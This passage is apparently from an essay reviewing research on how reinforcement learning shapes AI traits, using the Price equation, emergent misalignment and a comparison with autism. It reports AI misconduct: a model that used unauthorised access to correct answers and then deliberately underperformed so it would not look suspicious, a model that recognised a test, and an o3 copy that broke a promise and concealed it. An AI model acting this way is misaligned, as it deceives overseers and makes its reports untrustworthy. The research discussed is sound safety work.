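Cov stands for covariance, which is positive when answers with more of the trait tend to become more probable. Suppose half of a model's answers agree with a hint from the user, and the hints are usually right. The grader rewards answers only for being correct, not for agreeing, but answers that agree with the hint are more often correct. If a training step makes them 1.2 times as probable and the others 0.8 times as probable, the covariance is (0.5 × 1.2) − 0.5, or 0.1, and the share of answers that agree rises from 50% to 60%.

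In a simulation, Soubki and colleagues held the reward function fixed and varied how common the trait was at first and how strongly it was correlated with success. The trait spread when it tended to accompany success and became rarer when it tended to accompany failure. It could not spread if no answer had it. They then trained a small language model on arithmetic problems, with hints that were right between 10% and 90% of the time. The equation closely matched the measured changes in how strongly a wrong hint influenced the model.

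Two systems with the same reward function can therefore develop different traits, depending on what happens to accompany success in their training. Even a perfect copy of the innate human reward function might not produce human values in a machine with surroundings very different from a child's.

In 2025, Betley and colleagues drew attention to "emergent misalignment", in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads a language model to misbehave in unrelated situations. Soubki and colleagues propose hitchhiking as a mechanism for it. Good behaviour may also spread. Researchers at OpenAI added a small amount of training that rewarded traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare in conversations about health, law, engineering and other subjects. They found evidence that behaviour also improved in situations outside the training.

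Predicting which traits will spread is harder. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures involved. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to explore one such pressure, and proposes that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely.

Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that misbehaviour fell faster when they added unused tools and more varied instructions to safety training. The hypothesis and the finding could both be right, because varied training should favour whatever behaviour succeeds across all the tasks. Honesty can succeed that widely if the graders reliably reward it, but so can pleasing the graders.

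### Understanding people without caring about them

Some language models can anticipate fairly subtle human reactions, although they never had a baby's attraction to faces. This counts against the missing-instincts argument, which implies that an AI would have trouble understanding people. Højmark and colleagues cite a case in which Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". In another case, GPT-5.5 faced a choice between a grader's preference and a user's, recognised it as a test, and wrote its code the way the user preferred.

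These examples are selected, and predicting an examiner's suspicions is different from noticing that a friend is lonely, so they do not show that models understand people as well as other people do. But they make it hard to argue that a system without human social instincts must understand people poorly. A model, too, can compensate by learning from an enormous amount of text.

This kind of understanding does not imply concern. In one transcript, a late copy of o3 recalled that OpenAI's leadership treated any broken commitment as a serious failure, even if the agent finished the task. It then made its promise to the supervisor, broke it, and did not tell the user. The researchers chose this transcript as an illustration, but the 78-point difference does not depend on it. A machine like this combines understanding with a lack of concern, which makes psychopathy a closer comparison than autism,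 although the resemblance may go no further.

Testing whether a model cares is much harder. The Animal Welfare Alignment Newsletter's *Stated values, revealed habits* argues that reward-seeking makes models' reports of their own preferences hard to trust, and that "values" may be a misleading metaphor for behaviour that depends so much on context. Kutasov and colleagues found that a model trained on the constitution gave different answers about what "Claude" believes and what it believes itself. A short test of a model is also much weaker evidence of caring than a self-advocate's years of campaigning.

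### Changing the reward and repeating the run

Experiments on language models can isolate a cause much better than comparisons between people, who differ in many ways at once. For example, Soubki and colleagues used the same problems and reward in each repetition of their arithmetic experiment, and varied only the hints.

Researchers can also check their methods on AI models trained to have a known aim. Højmark and colleagues trained three such models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. Their method correctly identified whom the model was trained to please in most tests, although it did less well with the one trained to please users. Scientists who scan autistic people's brains cannot check the coin-and-smile game this way, because they cannot create a person whose response to social reward they already know.

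Training runs that differ only by chance, and in the rewards that follow from it, can produce models with different personas. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) had a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, score its own answers from 0 to 9 and used those scores as its reward. Zhong ran this training 60 times, with the same starting model and the same questions in the same order. One resulting model claimed human-like feelings, another professed love for the universe, and another loyally supported "the Party". One learned to praise its own answer as a "full Band 10/10".

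Zhong describes the work as mostly a toy project, and few developers would let a model choose its own reward. Still, all 60 models were trained on the same human writing. Evidently, later reward can still change a model's character after that training.

### The three arguments applied to each kind of AI

The experiments affect each argument differently, and the result also depends on which kind of AI the argument is about.

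| | Language model | Brain-like AGI without human culture |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness argument | Text can supply human values, but later reward can override them | Very little support |
| Missing-instincts argument | Weak about understanding people, still open about caring for them | A serious concern, especially about caring |
| Competence argument | Largely confirmed | Probably correct |

The robustness argument is weakest for a brain-like AGI. Autistic people grow up in a human culture and probably with mostly ordinary innate reward, so their values cannot show what would happen to a mind with neither.

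The missing-instincts argument has the opposite pattern. A brain-like AGI that had never learned from people or their writing would have to figure people out by observing them. It might do this very well if it were intelligent enough, but observing people would not make it care about them. Its programmers would have to make it care through the reward function.

Evidence from autistic people is hardly necessary for the competence argument any more, because language models write working software without ever having had a human social drive. One could object that the models learned from people who had those drives, much as everyone in Byrnes's comparison grew up among such people. AlphaZero is a partial answer because it did not learn from human culture, but chess is far narrower than the work a general AI would do.

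### How far the experiments reach

Some of these experiments used very small models, and larger ones may learn differently. Højmark and colleagues studied copies of o3 without safety training, so their figures do not describe the version that OpenAI released. Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with Anthropic's small and medium-sized models and warn that their methods may work less well on more capable models. They also do not claim that teaching a model good reasons would stop it from cheating when training rewards cheating.

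Every language model in these experiments learned from human writing before it received any reward. The experiments therefore have the same range restriction as studies of people when used as evidence about minds in general. An experimenter can change a model's reward dramatically, but the model still starts with vast knowledge of human life. A brain-like AGI could receive reward from its first moment, as a baby does, and might keep learning for as long as it ran.

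General principles are more likely than percentages to apply to such a system. The full Price equation, which has a second term for traits that change inside the model, holds for any learner whose training makes some behaviours more probable and others less. But to use it, engineers would have to measure which traits accompany reward in the new system, which they cannot do until they have built at least part of it.
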